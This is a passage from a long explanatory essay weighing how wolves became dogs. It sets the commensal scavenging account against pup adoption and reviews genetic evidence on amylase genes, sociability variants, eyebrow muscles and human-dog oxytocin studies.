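Critics also argued that natural selection could not have turned wolves into dogs quickly enough. *Rapid evolution of prehistoric dogs from wolves by natural and sexual selection* (Elzinga, Kulwicki and colleagues, 2025) tested this objection with an agent-based model, a computer simulation that follows individual animals. Each run starts with 500 wolves and covers 15,000 years.

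Every animal has an age, a sex and a tolerance of people between 0 and 1. Animals near 0 behave like wild wolves, animals near 1 behave like dogs, and most start close to the wolf end. The simulation repeats the same steps every year:

1. The total food supply drifts up or down at random. Part of it is human food, which animals can get only by scavenging.
2. The animals compete for human food. More tolerant animals tend to go first, and each one succeeds with a probability equal to its tolerance.
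3. Animals that got no human food compete for wild food, where low tolerance is an advantage. Those that fail again starve.
4. Some of the survivors die of other causes.
5. Adult females may mate. A pup's tolerance usually falls between those of its parents, give or take a little, but one pup in a hundred gets a completely random value.

Under these rules, animals that specialise in scraps or in hunting eat more reliably than animals with intermediate tolerance. If an animal with tolerance *t* gets one try at each kind of food, its chance of eating is *t* + (1 − *t*)², which is 91 percent for a tolerance of either 0.1 or 0.9 and 75 percent for a tolerance of 0.5. But when a scavenger mates with a hunter, most of their pups have intermediate tolerance, and this keeps the population from dividing.

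Whether the population split depended on how the animals chose mates. In some runs, females mated with males at random. In others, they considered only males whose tolerance was within 0.2 of their own, and favoured the most similar. Elzinga and colleagues counted a split only if a statistical test found more than one distinct group for 1,500 years in a row. No runs with random mating produced a split, but 74.2 percent of those with mate preference did. The median time to a split was 8,030 years, which fits within the roughly 12,000 years in which dogs probably originated.

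But the figure of 74.2 percent comes from one set of default values. When the team varied those values widely and kept mate preference on, only 6.7 percent of runs split. The amount of human food was one of the settings that mattered most. By default, it made up 15 percent of the food supply throughout, or rose steadily from nothing to 30 percent. At 15 percent, human leftovers would keep about 75 of the 500 animals alive each year, which is a lot for Ice Age hunters to provide. Many splits were also temporary. The median split lasted 3,425 years, although half began with about 7,000 years or more left in the simulation. Real dogs have remained distinct from wolves for far longer.

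The simulation also leaves out people, who could kill wolves that came too close or move camp and take the food supply with them. Elzinga and colleagues therefore claim only that lack of time is not enough to rule out the commensal account. They think the objection about food may have "substantial merit".

### Whether Ice Age camps had room for wolves

Serpell considers the commensal account untenable, largely because of that objection about food. He cites estimates that during the coldest part of the Ice Age, people lived at densities of 2 to 12 per 100 square kilometres, and Europe's entire population averaged fewer than 30,000. A wolf needs up to 3 kilograms of protein-rich food a day to breed successfully. A pack of six would therefore need up to 18 kilograms a day from a small group of people who regularly moved on.

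Those people may also have left less behind than one might expect. Recent hunter-gatherers have often had strict rules about the remains of animals they kill. The Koyukon of Alaska believe that wasting meat or letting scavengers defile it brings bad luck or illness. It is unknown whether Ice Age hunters had similar rules.

According to Serpell, the dump dogs that inspired the Coppingers are a poor guide to this period. They live near dense human populations with bad waste collection, and even there so many pups die that some groups survive only because abandoned or lost dogs keep joining them. The Coppingers' summary starts with people creating "a new niche, the village", but the oldest confirmed dogs lived with mobile hunter-gatherers.

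Defenders of the commensal account could reply that some camps did produce a great deal of waste. Between 40,000 and 24,000 years ago, people in central and eastern Europe left huge heaps of mammoth bones, and if these came from successful hunts, there would have been plenty of meat to scavenge. Some archaeologists think instead that people collected old bones to build with because there was little wood. Defenders could also reply that wolves need not have lived entirely on scraps, since they could have hunted for most of the year and visited camps when game was scarce. Camps would then have needed to produce less waste, but wolves that still hunted would have kept meeting and mating with other wolves, which makes it harder to explain how a separate population formed.

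The danger to people is a further problem. Four wolves in Canada's Algonquin Provincial Park attacked people on five occasions between 1987 and 2000, after weeks or months of hanging around campgrounds and taking food from campers. French archives record more than 3,000 fatal wolf attacks between the fifteenth and twentieth centuries, mainly on women and children, and most of the wolves were not rabid. Serpell doubts that parents in an Ice Age camp would have let fearless wolves wander nearby.

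People might have killed the aggressive wolves and left the rest alone. Vitale, Sinding and Feuerborn (2026), in *Living Technology*, describe a similar process, in which people removed the most aggressive animals first and the remaining population became calmer. This would make the commensal account easier to defend, but it would also mean that from an early stage people were deciding which wolves lived.

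Another of Serpell's arguments may also weaken his evidence about danger. When he defends pup adoption, he suggests that Ice Age wolves may have been easier to live with than modern ones, whose ancestors survived thousands of years of persecution by livestock keepers. If that is right, wolf attacks in recent centuries may make the scavenging wolves of the Ice Age seem more dangerous than they were.

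#### Surplus meat in winter

*Excess protein enabled dog domestication during severe Ice Age winters* (Lahtinen, Clinnick and colleagues, 2021) offers a different solution to the food problem. People cannot live on lean meat alone, because the liver can process only so much protein. Lahtinen and colleagues put the limit at about 20 percent of a person's energy needs, although Arctic hunter-gatherers sometimes reach 45 percent for a season. Eating much more can cause diarrhoea and, in extreme cases, death. Wolves can live on lean meat for months. In an Ice Age winter, when plants were scarce and game animals had used up their fat, hunters would have had meat they could not safely eat but wolves could.

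The team estimated the surplus for the main animals that wolves hunt. They assumed that people got 45 percent of their energy from protein and the other 55 percent from the animal's fat. For every 100 grams of dry carcass, the unused energy in kilojoules is:

left over = (grams of protein × 17) − (grams of fat × 38 × 45/55)

A gram of protein contains 17 kilojoules and a gram of fat contains 38. A lean animal with 70 grams of protein and 15 grams of fat, for example, would provide 1,190 kilojoules from protein and 570 from fat. With that much fat, a person could use about 466 kilojoules of the protein, leaving 724, or about 60 percent of the protein's energy. The team found a surplus in every kind of prey except members of the weasel family. They deliberately used the higher limit on protein, 45 percent of energy, and a limit of 20 percent would leave a larger surplus.

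The calculation shows that people could have spared meat for wolves in winter, but not that they did. Lahtinen and colleagues think people did feed wolves, and kept them as pets. They reject the idea that wolves lived off rubbish, partly because early dogs seemed to have eaten different food from people. But that evidence came from supposed dogs at Ice Age sites in Belgium, Ukraine and Russia, including the Goyet and Eliseevichi wolves. Without it, surplus meat would fit either account, since wolves could also have eaten lean carcasses that hunters left behind.

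### Raising wolf pups

The pup-adoption account goes back to Francis Galton, who argued in 1865 that people everywhere like to catch and tame young animals. Most of these pets would have died, escaped or been chased off. The few that were hardy, easy to manage and fond of people would have stayed and bred. Serpell thinks the habit is a by-product of people's evolved tendency to help care for babies that are not their own, which sometimes extends to the young of other species.

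Wolf pups form their main attachments between about one and three weeks of age, then quickly become afraid of strangers. To get a sociable wolf, people have to take the pup while it is still nearly blind and drinking milk. The Coppingers thought this made the idea that people raised wolves a romantic fantasy. Serpell replies that women in several hunter-gatherer societies have breastfed wild pups. He also quotes the eighteenth-century explorer Samuel Hearne, who often saw people in northern North America take pups out of a den, play with them and put them back carefully, sometimes after painting the pups' faces red.

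The best-documented case comes from Australia. *The human-initiated model of wolf domestication* (Brumm, Germonpré and Koungoulos, 2023) reviews what early settlers and anthropologists wrote about Aboriginal people and dingoes, which belong to the dog lineage but live and breed in the wild. People raided dens when the pups were about two to four weeks old. They ate many of the pups but kept some, often those with unusual colouring. Women nursed them, carried them like babies, named them and made them part of the family.

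As the pups grew up, people mostly stopped feeding them. Most dingoes went back to the bush at one to two years old, when they were ready to breed. In one northern community, people poisoned those that refused to leave. People raided the dens again the following season.

The main difficulty for the pup-adoption account is that taming a wolf does not change the genes it passes on to its pups. For adoption to lead to domestication, tame animals have to breed with one another, and people have to keep the friendlier offspring. Dingoes have lived in Australia for more than 3,000 years. People there knew how to raise them and were deeply attached to them, but across most of the continent no separate tame population appeared.

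Researchers have suggested several solutions to this problem. Mech and Janssens (2022) argue in *An assessment of current wolf Canis lupus domestication hypotheses* that regular feeding was the key. Well-fed adults would have stayed near the camp, kept wild wolves away and bred with each other, while people got rid of any that caused trouble. According to Brumm and colleagues, this would have worked only if the wolves used the same dens every year and people returned to the same places. Another suggestion is that people tied up tame females until they gave birth, then killed them and kept the pups.

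Brumm and colleagues propose an arrangement in which people did not need to keep adult wolves. Tame wolves could have left to breed but settled close to places where large groups of people gathered each year. When people next looked for pups, they would often have found the young of wolves they had raised. Over many generations, their choice of pups could have changed the wolves living nearby.

There may be signs of this in south-eastern Australia, where Aboriginal communities were larger and moved less. People there buried tame dingoes, some well past breeding age, and a few of these dingoes had smaller teeth or shorter snouts than wild ones. Two had fish in their stomachs, probably from human catches. Plentiful fish may have made it easier to keep adult animals. The mothers of the Pınarbaşı pups also seem to have eaten food from the water, which fits this idea. But most of the buried dingoes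 looked like wild ones, and Brumm and colleagues don't know what caused the differences in the others.

Vitale and colleagues suggest that using dogs for transport kept them genetically separate from wolves. Hunters in northern Greenland report that sled dog-wolf hybrids pull badly because of their body shape, and researchers have found no Arctic wolf ancestry in the genomes of more than 100 Greenland sled dogs. If people used early dogs to drag loads, they may have had little reason to breed from hybrids. However, the oldest remains of dog sledding are only about 9,000 years old, and Vitale and colleagues stress that they have no evidence from the time when dogs first appeared.

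### Two wolves on a Baltic island

People in Europe may also have kept wolves without turning them into dogs. Stora Karlsö is an island of about 2.5 square kilometres in the Baltic Sea, some 80 kilometres from the Swedish mainland, and no land bridge ever joined it to Scandinavia. In a cave there, excavators found thick layers of human refuse, mostly seal bones. Girdland-Flink, Bergström and colleagues tested the remains of two canids from those layers, one about 4,700 years old and the other about 3,200 years old (*Gray wolves in an anthropogenic context on a small island*, 2025).

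Both animals were wolves. Their DNA best matched that of a wolf from mainland Sweden and showed no statistically significant sign of dog ancestry. The DNA was sparse, particularly from the older animal, so the team could not rule out a small amount of dog ancestry.

Several other findings suggest that people had some control over them:

- **Location.** No wolf bones have come from sites of the period on Gotland, the larger island nearby, and wolves would have struggled to reach Stora Karlsö alone.
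- **Diet.** Both animals ate a lot of food from the sea. The older one seems to have eaten plenty of fish, which wolves find hard to catch for themselves.
- **Size.** The younger animal was larger than the local dogs but small for a wolf.
- **Genetic diversity.** The younger animal also had less genetic diversity than any of the 72 other ancient wolves in the comparison. Inbreeding in a small captive group would produce this result.
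- **Injury.** Damage near the same animal's elbow had probably made it hard to move around for a long time, yet it survived.

None of this is conclusive. A wolf could have crossed 80 kilometres of sea ice, though that is close to the longest crossing researchers consider plausible. Low genetic diversity also occurs in small wild populations, and some wolves today have even less. The bones could have arrived in imported hides, but hides don't normally include the upper foreleg and would not explain the seafood in the wolves' diet. Girdland-Flink and colleagues therefore treat human control as a possibility and do not rule out natural dispersal. The two animals lived about 1,500 years apart, so they are also weak evidence for a lasting captive population.

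If people did bring these wolves to the island, then taming wolves was practical and someone thought it worth doing. But the wolves lived more than 10,000 years after the first dogs, and people on the island had dogs too, so the wolves cannot show how dogs began. Like the dingoes, they suggest that people could keep wild canids without ending up with a new domestic animal.

### Which evidence can tell the accounts apart

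The two accounts imply different things about the earliest dogs, but most of the differences should appear only at the very beginning of domestication, and all the confirmed dogs are later.

| Evidence | Expected if wolves came for food | Expected if people raised pups | What researchers have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burials | None until people came to value the animals | Possible from the start, even for tame wolves | Pups buried near people at Pınarbaşı, when dogs already existed |
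| Diet | Scraps of human food | Food that people gave them | Some overlap with human food, with no way to tell scraps from gifts |
| Isolation from wolves | Gradual, and only if bold animals mated together | Little while people still took pups from wild dens, then more once tame animals bred in camp | Dogs in western Eurasia already largely separate |
| Exchange of dogs | Dogs wander between camps, and people trade them later | People can carry or give away pups from the start | Closely related dogs among unrelated human groups |

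Burials reveal little about how domestication started. At Uyun al-Hammam in Jordan, between 17,000 and 14,000 years ago, people buried a fox with two humans. The excavators thought the fox had been a companion, but foxes did not become domestic animals there. A grave can show that someone valued an animal, but not whether it started as a scavenger or as a pet that people raised.

Marsh and colleagues found that very little wolf ancestry entered the early dog population of western Eurasia, which is the most informative evidence so far. In Australia, people who wanted tame dingoes had to keep fetching them from wild dens. If the first people to keep dogs in western Eurasia had continued to do this with local wolves, wolf ancestry should have kept entering the dog population. Most dogs there were therefore probably already the offspring of other dogs. This is evidence against people raiding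 dens for pups over a long period in that region, but people somewhere else could still have started by adopting pups thousands of years earlier.

The same finding is also a problem for a simple commensal account, because animals feeding at the edge of a camp would still have met wolves. That account therefore works only if there was something like the mate preference in the simulation, and nobody knows whether Ice Age wolves had one.

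Bones from the right period might not settle the matter either. Brumm and colleagues expect pup adoption to have left few pup skeletons, because small bones rarely survive. They also expect many adult wolf bones with cut marks, because people also killed wolves for meat and fur. Almost any collection of wolf bones would fit those expectations. A series of early remains from the dog lineage, dated between 28,000 and 15,800 years ago, would be more useful. If the animals lived on scraps for many generations and showed no sign of handling, that would favour the commensal account. Chemical traces of human milk in very young animals would favour adoption.

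For now, pup adoption fits better with what researchers know about wolves and mobile hunters, but it doesn't explain well how a breeding population formed. Both accounts could also be partly right. Wolves might have lingered near camps while people took pups from the nearest dens, as in the looser arrangement that Brumm and colleagues propose. There would then be no single answer to who began the relationship.

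### Other animals that came uninvited

Even if wolves approached people first, dogs might not have had any influence over what followed. Other species offer a way to test this. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder sorted animals by three pathways into domestication, and Greger Larson and Dorian Fuller used this scheme in *The Evolution of Animal Domestication* (2014). On the commensal pathway, animals come to human settlements for food. On the prey pathway, hunters begin to manage the animals they used to hunt, as with sheep, goats and cattle. On the directed pathway, people who already keep livestock set out to domesticate a new species, such as the horse or the donkey.

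The scheme places dogs on the commensal pathway, and the International Wolf Center's *How did wolves become dogs?* lists Larson and Fuller among the supporters of self-domestication. If people raised the first dogs from pups, dogs belong on a human-directed pathway, in the wider sense of any route that starts with people capturing, rearing or breeding animals on purpose. Dogs still wouldn't fit Zeder's directed pathway very well, because Ice Age people had no other domestic animals to learn from.

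Cats, pigs and chickens are also on the commensal pathway. Wildcats probably came to early farming villages to catch the mice that lived on stored grain. Wild boar could eat village refuse, and jungle fowl, the ancestors of chickens, could feed on grain in and around fields. (Serpell disagrees about chickens, which he lists among the animals that scavenging cannot easily explain.)

These similar beginnings led to very different lives. Many cats still roam freely, hunt for some of their food and choose their own mates unless someone neuters them. On industrial farms, people decide when pigs and chickens breed, what they eat and when they die. A chicken raised for meat usually lives about six weeks, and hatcheries in many countries kill the male chicks of egg-laying breeds soon after they hatch. Even if the ancestors of chickens approached people first, that has not protected their descendants.

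The differences have more to do with what people wanted from each animal. A cat can catch mice when it is free to hunt, and as a pet it is worth more alive than dead. Pigs and chickens provide meat, so people profit from controlling their growth and killing them young. *Back to the Future* quotes Zeder's definition of domestication, in which one organism gains "a significant degree of influence over the reproduction and care of another". People gained that influence over pigs and chickens long after the first animals had come looking for food.

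Animals can also receive affection in a relationship that people started. People took the dingo pups from their dens and often ate their littermates. But the women who raised the pups breastfed them, and families grieved deeply when a favourite died. However, the same people stopped feeding most of the dingoes before they were fully grown.

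## Which species changed genetically

If dogs changed what humans want, part of the change could be genetic. People who liked dogs might have raised more children than people who didn't, and passed some of that liking on to them. Cowen's word "co-evolved" suggests something like this. Dogs differ from wolves in several ways that look like adaptations to life with people, though later work has complicated each example. There is much less evidence that people adapted to dogs.

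### Extra genes for digesting starch

Wolves live mostly on meat, but many dogs do well on bread, rice or porridge. To digest these foods, an animal needs amylase, an enzyme that breaks starch into sugar. The gene *AMY2B* codes for the amylase that the pancreas makes. Almost all wolves have two copies, one from each parent, while most dogs have more. Each extra copy is associated with about 5.4 percent more amylase activity in the blood.

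The first large comparison found two copies of AMY2B, a gene for digesting starch, in each of 35 wolves and an average of 7.4 times as many in 136 dogs, according to *Genome Sequencing Highlights the Dynamic Early History of Dogs*. The extra copies seemed to have helped early dogs live on farmers' refuse. But dogs are thousands of years older than farming, and not all dogs have the extra copies. The dingo has two, and the Siberian husky, which Arctic hunters bred, has three or four. The saluki, from the region where farming began, has 29.

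*Diet adaptation in dog reflects spread of prehistoric agriculture* (Arendt, Cairns and colleagues, 2016) counted copies in 392 dogs and 51 wolves using a more precise method, which divides a DNA sample among thousands of droplets. The median dog had ten copies, about a fivefold increase, which is smaller than first reported. Dogs from regions with prehistoric farming had a median of 11, and dogs from Australia and the Arctic had a median of three. New Guinea singing dogs and dingoes are close relatives, but people farmed in New Guinea and not in Australia. The singing dogs had a median of 9.5 copies and the dingoes had two. Alaskan malamutes, an exception to the pattern, also had a median of 9.5.

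Ollivier, Tresset and colleagues (2016) concluded from ancient DNA that selection for extra copies of Amy2B began at least 7,000 years ago. In *Amy2B copy number variation reveals starch diet adaptations in ancient European dogs*, they tried to count copies in 88 ancient animals and got results from 13. One dog from a Romanian farming site, between 6,000 and 7,000 years old, had 12 to 20 copies, depending on the measurement. Other dogs from early farming sites still had two.

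Bergström, Frantz and colleagues (2020), in *Origins and Genetic Legacy of Prehistoric Dogs*, reached a similar view after sequencing 27 ancient dog genomes. Dogs that lived with hunter-gatherers had few copies, although the one from Veretye may have had slightly more than a wolf. By about 6,000 years ago, some dogs in Iran and Spain had as many as modern dogs. The team concluded that the increase was not part of early domestication and became widespread only several thousand years after people began to live on starchy crops.

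Dogs may have started eating starch before their own genes changed. *Why Anthropologists Should Study Dogs*, a review by Smith (2026), gives one example from the preserved dung of Bronze Age dogs in Italy. These dogs had no extra amylase genes, but their gut microbes produced far more amylase than those of modern dogs. Researchers had also proposed that selection changed two genes involved in later steps of starch digestion, but *Natural Selection at the Brush-Border* (2015) found no sign of positive selection in dogs on any of the genes it analysed.

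The extra amylase genes are still the best-documented case of dogs adapting to people. People took up farming for their own reasons, and dogs that could live on the leftovers had more pups.

### Genes linked to friendliness

A gene that made dogs friendlier to people would bear more directly on how the two species came to get along. The main candidates come from research on Williams-Beuren syndrome, a human condition in which part of one copy of chromosome 7 is missing. People with the syndrome are often extremely sociable. In *Structural variants in genes associated with human Williams-Beuren syndrome underlie stereotypical hypersociability* (2017), vonHoldt and colleagues proposed that changes in the matching region of dog DNA help explain why dogs take such an interest in people. They found 89 structural variants there, according to the review *WBSCR Locus*. Four of these, all short pieces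 of DNA that can copy themselves into new places, were associated with how much attention dogs paid to social cues.

One of the four is an insertion of 187 DNA letters in a gene called *GTF2I*. The older form of the gene contains the insertion, and the form associated with very sociable dogs lacks it. But the older form is still common in dogs, so the sociable form is evidently not essential to being a dog. *Canine hyper-sociability structural variants associated with altered three-dimensional chromatin state* (Tandon, Kubinyi and colleagues, 2024) reports that 5 of 16 dogs in the 2017 study had the older form.

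To find out what the insertion does, Tandon and colleagues examined brainstem tissue from six elderly male dogs, three with the insertion and three without. The DNA folded differently in the two groups, and cells seemed to use one segment of the gene more often when the insertion was present. However, that difference in use narrowly missed the team's threshold for statistical significance after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The gene's overall activity did not differ. The study included few dogs and did not test behaviour directly, so it offers only a possible mechanism.

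There is better evidence that friendliness in dogs is partly inherited, whichever genes are responsible. Tandon and colleagues cite a heritability of 0.23 for dogs' social behaviour towards people, meaning that genetic differences account for about 23 percent of the variation among the dogs studied. Heritability depends on the population. For willingness to make contact with people, it was 0.38 in German shepherds but only 0.03 in rottweilers. Where heritability is well above zero, people can make later generations friendlier simply by keeping the friendly dogs.

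### The eyebrow muscle

The best-known claim about dogs adapting to people concerns a small muscle that raises the inner eyebrow and makes the eyes look larger. Kaminski, Waller and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs*, dissected the heads of four grey wolves and six dogs. The muscle was normally present in the dogs, but the wolves had only a few fibres or a small tendon in its place. According to the paper's results table, the Siberian husky also lacked this muscle, but according to the text, it lacked a different eye muscle.

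The team also filmed 27 shelter dogs and nine captive wolves for about two minutes each while a stranger stood in front of them. The median dog raised its inner eyebrows ten times and the median wolf twice. Only dogs made the most intense movements. Twenty of the dogs were Staffordshire bull terriers, so the sample is weak evidence about dogs in general.

Kaminski and colleagues suggested that people had, perhaps unconsciously, taken better care of dogs that made this expression, and that the muscle evolved as a result. Even if they are right, people already had the preference and dogs adapted to it. (How dogs' faces affect people is a separate question.)

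Later dissections cast doubt on whether the muscle evolved during domestication. Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Coyotes can do 'puppy dog eyes' too*, found it well developed in all ten coyotes they examined. DNA from four of the coyotes showed no significant dog ancestry, which is evidence against interbreeding as the explanation. The coyote lineage separated from that of wolves and dogs about a million years ago, long before dogs were domesticated.

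More distant relatives have the muscle too. *Raising an Eye at Facial Muscle Morphology in Canids* (Sexton, Diogo and colleagues, 2024) also concluded that it is not unique to dogs. *Beyond Domestication* (de Souza-Junior, Souza and colleagues, 2026) then found it in all 12 specimens of four South American species, whose ancestors split from those of wolves and dogs 9 to 10 million years ago. The muscle could have evolved separately in each lineage, but a simpler explanation is that their common ancestor had it and grey wolves mostly lost it.

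If so, the contrast Kaminski and colleagues found may reflect a change in wolves. The extinct wolves that dogs descend from might have had the muscle, and dogs would have kept it. Muscles rarely fossilise, so nobody can check. Cunningham and colleagues accept that human preferences could still have played a part. The comparison with grey wolves also rests on only four animals.

Domestication may instead have changed how the muscle works. According to de Souza-Junior and colleagues, dogs' facial muscles contain more fast-twitch fibres, which suit quick expressions and barking, while wolves' contain more slow-twitch fibres, which suit long howls. They also describe an experiment in which dogs raised their inner eyebrows more often when no person was present, and nearly always while moving their eyes. So a dog may raise its eyebrows mainly because it is looking at something.

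### Changes that people and dogs share

People have evolved since the first dogs appeared, and in his review Smith describes several changes that resemble those in dogs. Like dogs, people have extra copies of an amylase gene, though the human gene is for the amylase in saliva. Populations with a long history of farming tend to have more copies. In Tibet, both people and dogs carry modified versions of *EPAS1*, a gene that affects how the body copes with low oxygen. Tibetans inherited theirs from Denisovans, an extinct group of humans, and Tibetan dogs got theirs from local grey wolves.

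Neither case gives reason to think that dogs changed people. Both species live in thin air in Tibet, and both have eaten starchy food. Some people already had extra amylase genes before farming. Arendt and colleagues cite three European hunter-gatherers with 5, 6 and 13 copies. Smith thinks that parallels like these make dogs useful for testing ideas about human evolution. Anthropology.net's *Dogs and Human Evolution* (2026) replies that dogs are a weak independent test because they share so much of people's lives. The same objection applies to the claim that the two species shaped each other, since a shared environment can produce matching changes without either affecting the other.

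*Self-domestication in Homo sapiens* (2017) made a broader comparison of genes that appear to have been under selection in modern humans and in domestic animals. Humans and dogs shared 15 of these genes, more than chance would be likely to produce, while humans and wolves had no significant overlap. The study draws on the idea that humans domesticated themselves by selecting against aggression, an idea critics consider vague and poorly supported.

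The overlap between humans and dogs is weaker evidence for co-evolution than it looks, because humans and cattle had nine genes in common, which was also more than expected by chance. The study concluded that humans, dogs and cattle had gone through similar processes, not that dogs had caused the human changes. A list of shared genes cannot show which species changed first, or whether changes in one affected the other.

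Smith's review names no human gene that changed because of dogs. He was mainly looking for similarities between the species, so the omission is only weak evidence that no such gene exists.

### How milk changed people

Domestic animals can change human genes, and the clearest example is lactase persistence, the continued production of lactase into adulthood. Lactase is an enzyme that digests the sugar in milk, and most people produce much less of it after childhood. In several populations that kept dairy animals, a genetic variant that maintains production became common. People with the variant must have left more descendants than those without it, at least in some conditions.

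Herding and lactase persistence are only loosely linked. Smith notes that people in Europe consumed dairy products for thousands of years before selection favoured lactase persistence, and that many Central Asians consume a lot of dairy without having the trait. Fermentation may partly explain this, because it breaks down some of the milk sugar. The genetic variant for the trait may also have mattered most during famine or disease, when a bad reaction to milk could have been fatal.

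Cattle, sheep and goats therefore had a lasting genetic influence on people, but it did not make people care about the animals. Lactase persistence makes an animal's milk more useful to its owner, but the owner can still slaughter the animal. Even solid evidence that dogs had changed human genes would support the second premise only if those genes affected what people want.

In Europe and the Middle East, selection also favoured a variant in dogs that probably increases their production of lactase. The livestock that people kept seem to have caused this change in dogs' digestion.

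### How far people could have changed

One might suspect that humans have had too little time to evolve a liking for dogs. The breeder's equation gives a way to check:

*R* = *h*²*S*

*R*, the response, is how far the average of a trait moves in one generation. *S*, the selection differential, is the difference between the population's average and the parents' average, counting each parent once for every child. *h*² is heritability, the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences parents can pass on. If taller people have more children but height differences come entirely from diet, *h*² is zero and the next generation is no taller.

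Suppose fondness for dogs has a heritability of 0.3 and *S* is 0.01 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people differ). This is very weak selection, in which someone one standard deviation fonder of dogs than average has 1 percent more surviving children. If the average is two children, that is one extra child for every 50 such people.

Average fondness for dogs would then rise by 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.003 standard deviations, per generation. At 27 years per generation, there have been about 585 human generations since the oldest confirmed dog lived 15,800 years ago. The total rise would be 585 × 0.003, or about 1.8 standard deviations. A person of average fondness today would be fonder of dogs than about 96 percent of people were at the start.

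| Species | Heritability | Selection differential per generation | Generations | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.3 | 0.001 | 585 | 0.18 |
| Humans | 0.3 | 0.01 | 585 | 1.8 |
| Dogs | 0.3 | 0.01 | 4,000 to 5,000 | 12 to 15 |

*Selection differentials and shifts are in standard deviations. All inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration.*

People may therefore have had enough time to change genetically. But the calculation holds heritability and selection constant for almost 16,000 years, which is unrealistic. Dog lovers would have to keep their advantage through the Ice Age, the spread of farming and the growth of cities. If they did better in some periods and worse in others, because dogs also eat food and bite children, much of the genetic change would cancel out.

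The question is therefore whether people who were fond of dogs steadily left more children. They might have, because dogs help with some kinds of hunting and with herding. Smith cites an estimate that a nomadic shepherd can manage 300 to 400 sheep or goats alone but up to 500 with a dog. None of this evidence measures how many children anyone had. Owners also get these benefits whether or not they are fond of their dogs, so selection would favour fondness only if fonder owners got more from their dogs or were more likely to keep them.

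Dogs had many more generations to change than people did, and people could select among them far more harshly. If people bred only from the friendliest half of their dogs, *S* would be about 0.8 standard deviations. With the heritability of 0.23 that Tandon and colleagues cite, the dogs' average friendliness would rise by 1.8 standard deviations in about ten generations, or 30 to 40 years. Dogs had no comparable way to choose which people had children.

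Two historical cases suggest that people did not need to evolve a liking for dogs. Tasmania and the Andaman Islands had no dogs until European colonists brought them in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. According to Smith, dogs outnumbered people in both places within a few decades. Ethnographers reported that people became very fond of the dogs, named them and even breastfed them. Selection had no time to produce that fondness. Nobody measured how strongly different populations are drawn to dogs, so a small difference is possible, but the reports show that people without a long history of dog-keeping could become attached to dogs very quickly.

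### Where researchers have looked

Almost all the genetic changes recorded so far are in dogs, but researchers have looked much harder for them in dogs. *Identification of genomic variants putatively targeted by selection during dog domestication* (Cagan and Blass, 2016) compared the genomes of 69 dogs and seven wolves to find variants behind the differences between the two. One dog project alone has published about 2,000 genomes, by Smith's count, and plans to reach 10,000.

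Genetic change is also easier to study in dogs than in humans, because wolves show, if imperfectly, what dogs might have been like without people. Humans have no similar comparison group, since dogs spread to almost every society. Populations that got dogs late also differ from others in diet, climate and much else, so a genetic difference between them could have many causes.

A genetic change in human fondness for dogs would also be harder to detect than lactase persistence, which depends on variants with a large effect on one easily measured trait. Fondness for dogs would probably depend on many genes with tiny effects, as well as on upbringing, so researchers could have missed a modest shift. Even if a gene plainly showed signs of selection, those signs would not establish that dogs were the cause.

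More research on people could therefore make the record less one-sided. It is unlikely to show that humans changed as much as dogs, because dogs breed much faster and people have had so much control over which dogs breed.

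## How dogs win human care

Dogs could have changed what people want within a single lifetime, even if they left no mark on human genes. A child who grows up with a dog may become an adult who wouldn't think of living without one. But people may already have been inclined to care for anything with certain features, and dogs may have had or acquired those features.

Dogs gave people a new value if people now care about something they would not have cared about before. They triggered an existing value if people would always have cared for an animal with the right features, just as shower steam can set off a smoke alarm without changing what the alarm responds to.

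Smith describes Tasmanians and Andaman Islanders quickly growing fond of dogs, which suggests that dogs triggered a value they already had. If so, people should feel something similar towards other things that share the features that triggered it.

### Why puppies look like babies to people

Konrad Lorenz suggested in 1943 that a large forehead, big eyes and chubby cheeks make people respond as parents do. In *Reigning cats and dogs* (1997), the psychologist John Archer points out that the young of most birds and mammals share these features, so the same response can extend to other species.

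Such a response could plausibly have evolved because human babies cannot feed themselves or move around on their own for a long time. Adults who found them hard to ignore would have kept more of them alive. Responding to puppies as well may have done little harm, since ignoring one's own baby is a much worse mistake than cooing at a puppy.

People respond to the same features in other animals and in toys. Waller, Peirce and colleagues (2013), in *Paedomorphic Facial Expressions Give Dogs a Selective Advantage* ("paedomorphic" means keeping juvenile features into adulthood), cite experiments in which people preferred infant-like faces in dogs, cats and teddy bears. Scientific American's *Why Do We Have Pets?* describes students who handled tweezers faster and more deftly after seeing cute baby animals, as if preparing to deal with something fragile. The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams,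 in *In Case You Missed It…*, thinks the pleasure people take in such animals is spillover from mechanisms that evolved for human purposes.

Brain scans only partly fit this account. *Pet Face* (Borgi and Cirulli, 2016) describes a study of women who looked at pictures of their own child and their own dog. Both pictures increased activity in regions involved in emotion, reward and affiliation. But only the child's picture activated certain other reward regions that are important in romantic love and mother-infant bonding, while the dog's picture produced a stronger response in regions that process faces. The overlap is also weak evidence of a specifically parental feeling, because people find many things rewarding.

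A babylike face may not be the only trigger for human care. An anthropologist writing in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), like Serpell, traces pet keeping to an evolved tendency to help raise other people's children, and adds that a pet satisfies this tendency while requiring less than a child. If so, the human disposition would be broader than an attraction to big eyes, but still older than dogs.

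### Gaze and oxytocin

The best-known experiments on the bond between dogs and people concern oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth, nursing and attachment. In 2015, Nagasawa and colleagues reported in *Science* that dogs and their owners raise each other's oxytocin by looking at each other. They proposed a loop in which a dog's gaze raises its owner's oxytocin, the owner then strokes and talks to the dog more, and the dog's oxytocin rises too.

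*Dogs hijack the human bonding pathway* (MacLean and Hare, 2015) describes an experiment in which researchers measured oxytocin in the urine of 30 owners, 24 of them women, and their dogs before and after they interacted. The owners whose dogs gazed at them most had the largest increases in oxytocin, and the dogs' increases correlated with their owners'. Wolves showed no such pattern, even with the people who had raised them.

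The team then gave oxytocin to another group of dogs before they met their owners. Female dogs gazed at their owners for longer, and the owners' oxytocin rose. Male dogs showed no such effect.

Two commentaries, both with the same main title as the original paper, disputed the conclusion that the loop had evolved during domestication. Kekecs, Szollosi and colleagues (2016), in *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human–dog bonds*, reanalysed the data and found that the owner's sex seemed to matter more than the animal's species. Oxytocin tended to rise in women, but not in men, after time with either a dog or a wolf. About 82 percent of the dog owners were women, compared with 55 percent of the wolf owners. The effect of sex was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.054), while the effect of species was far from significant (*p* = 0.66).

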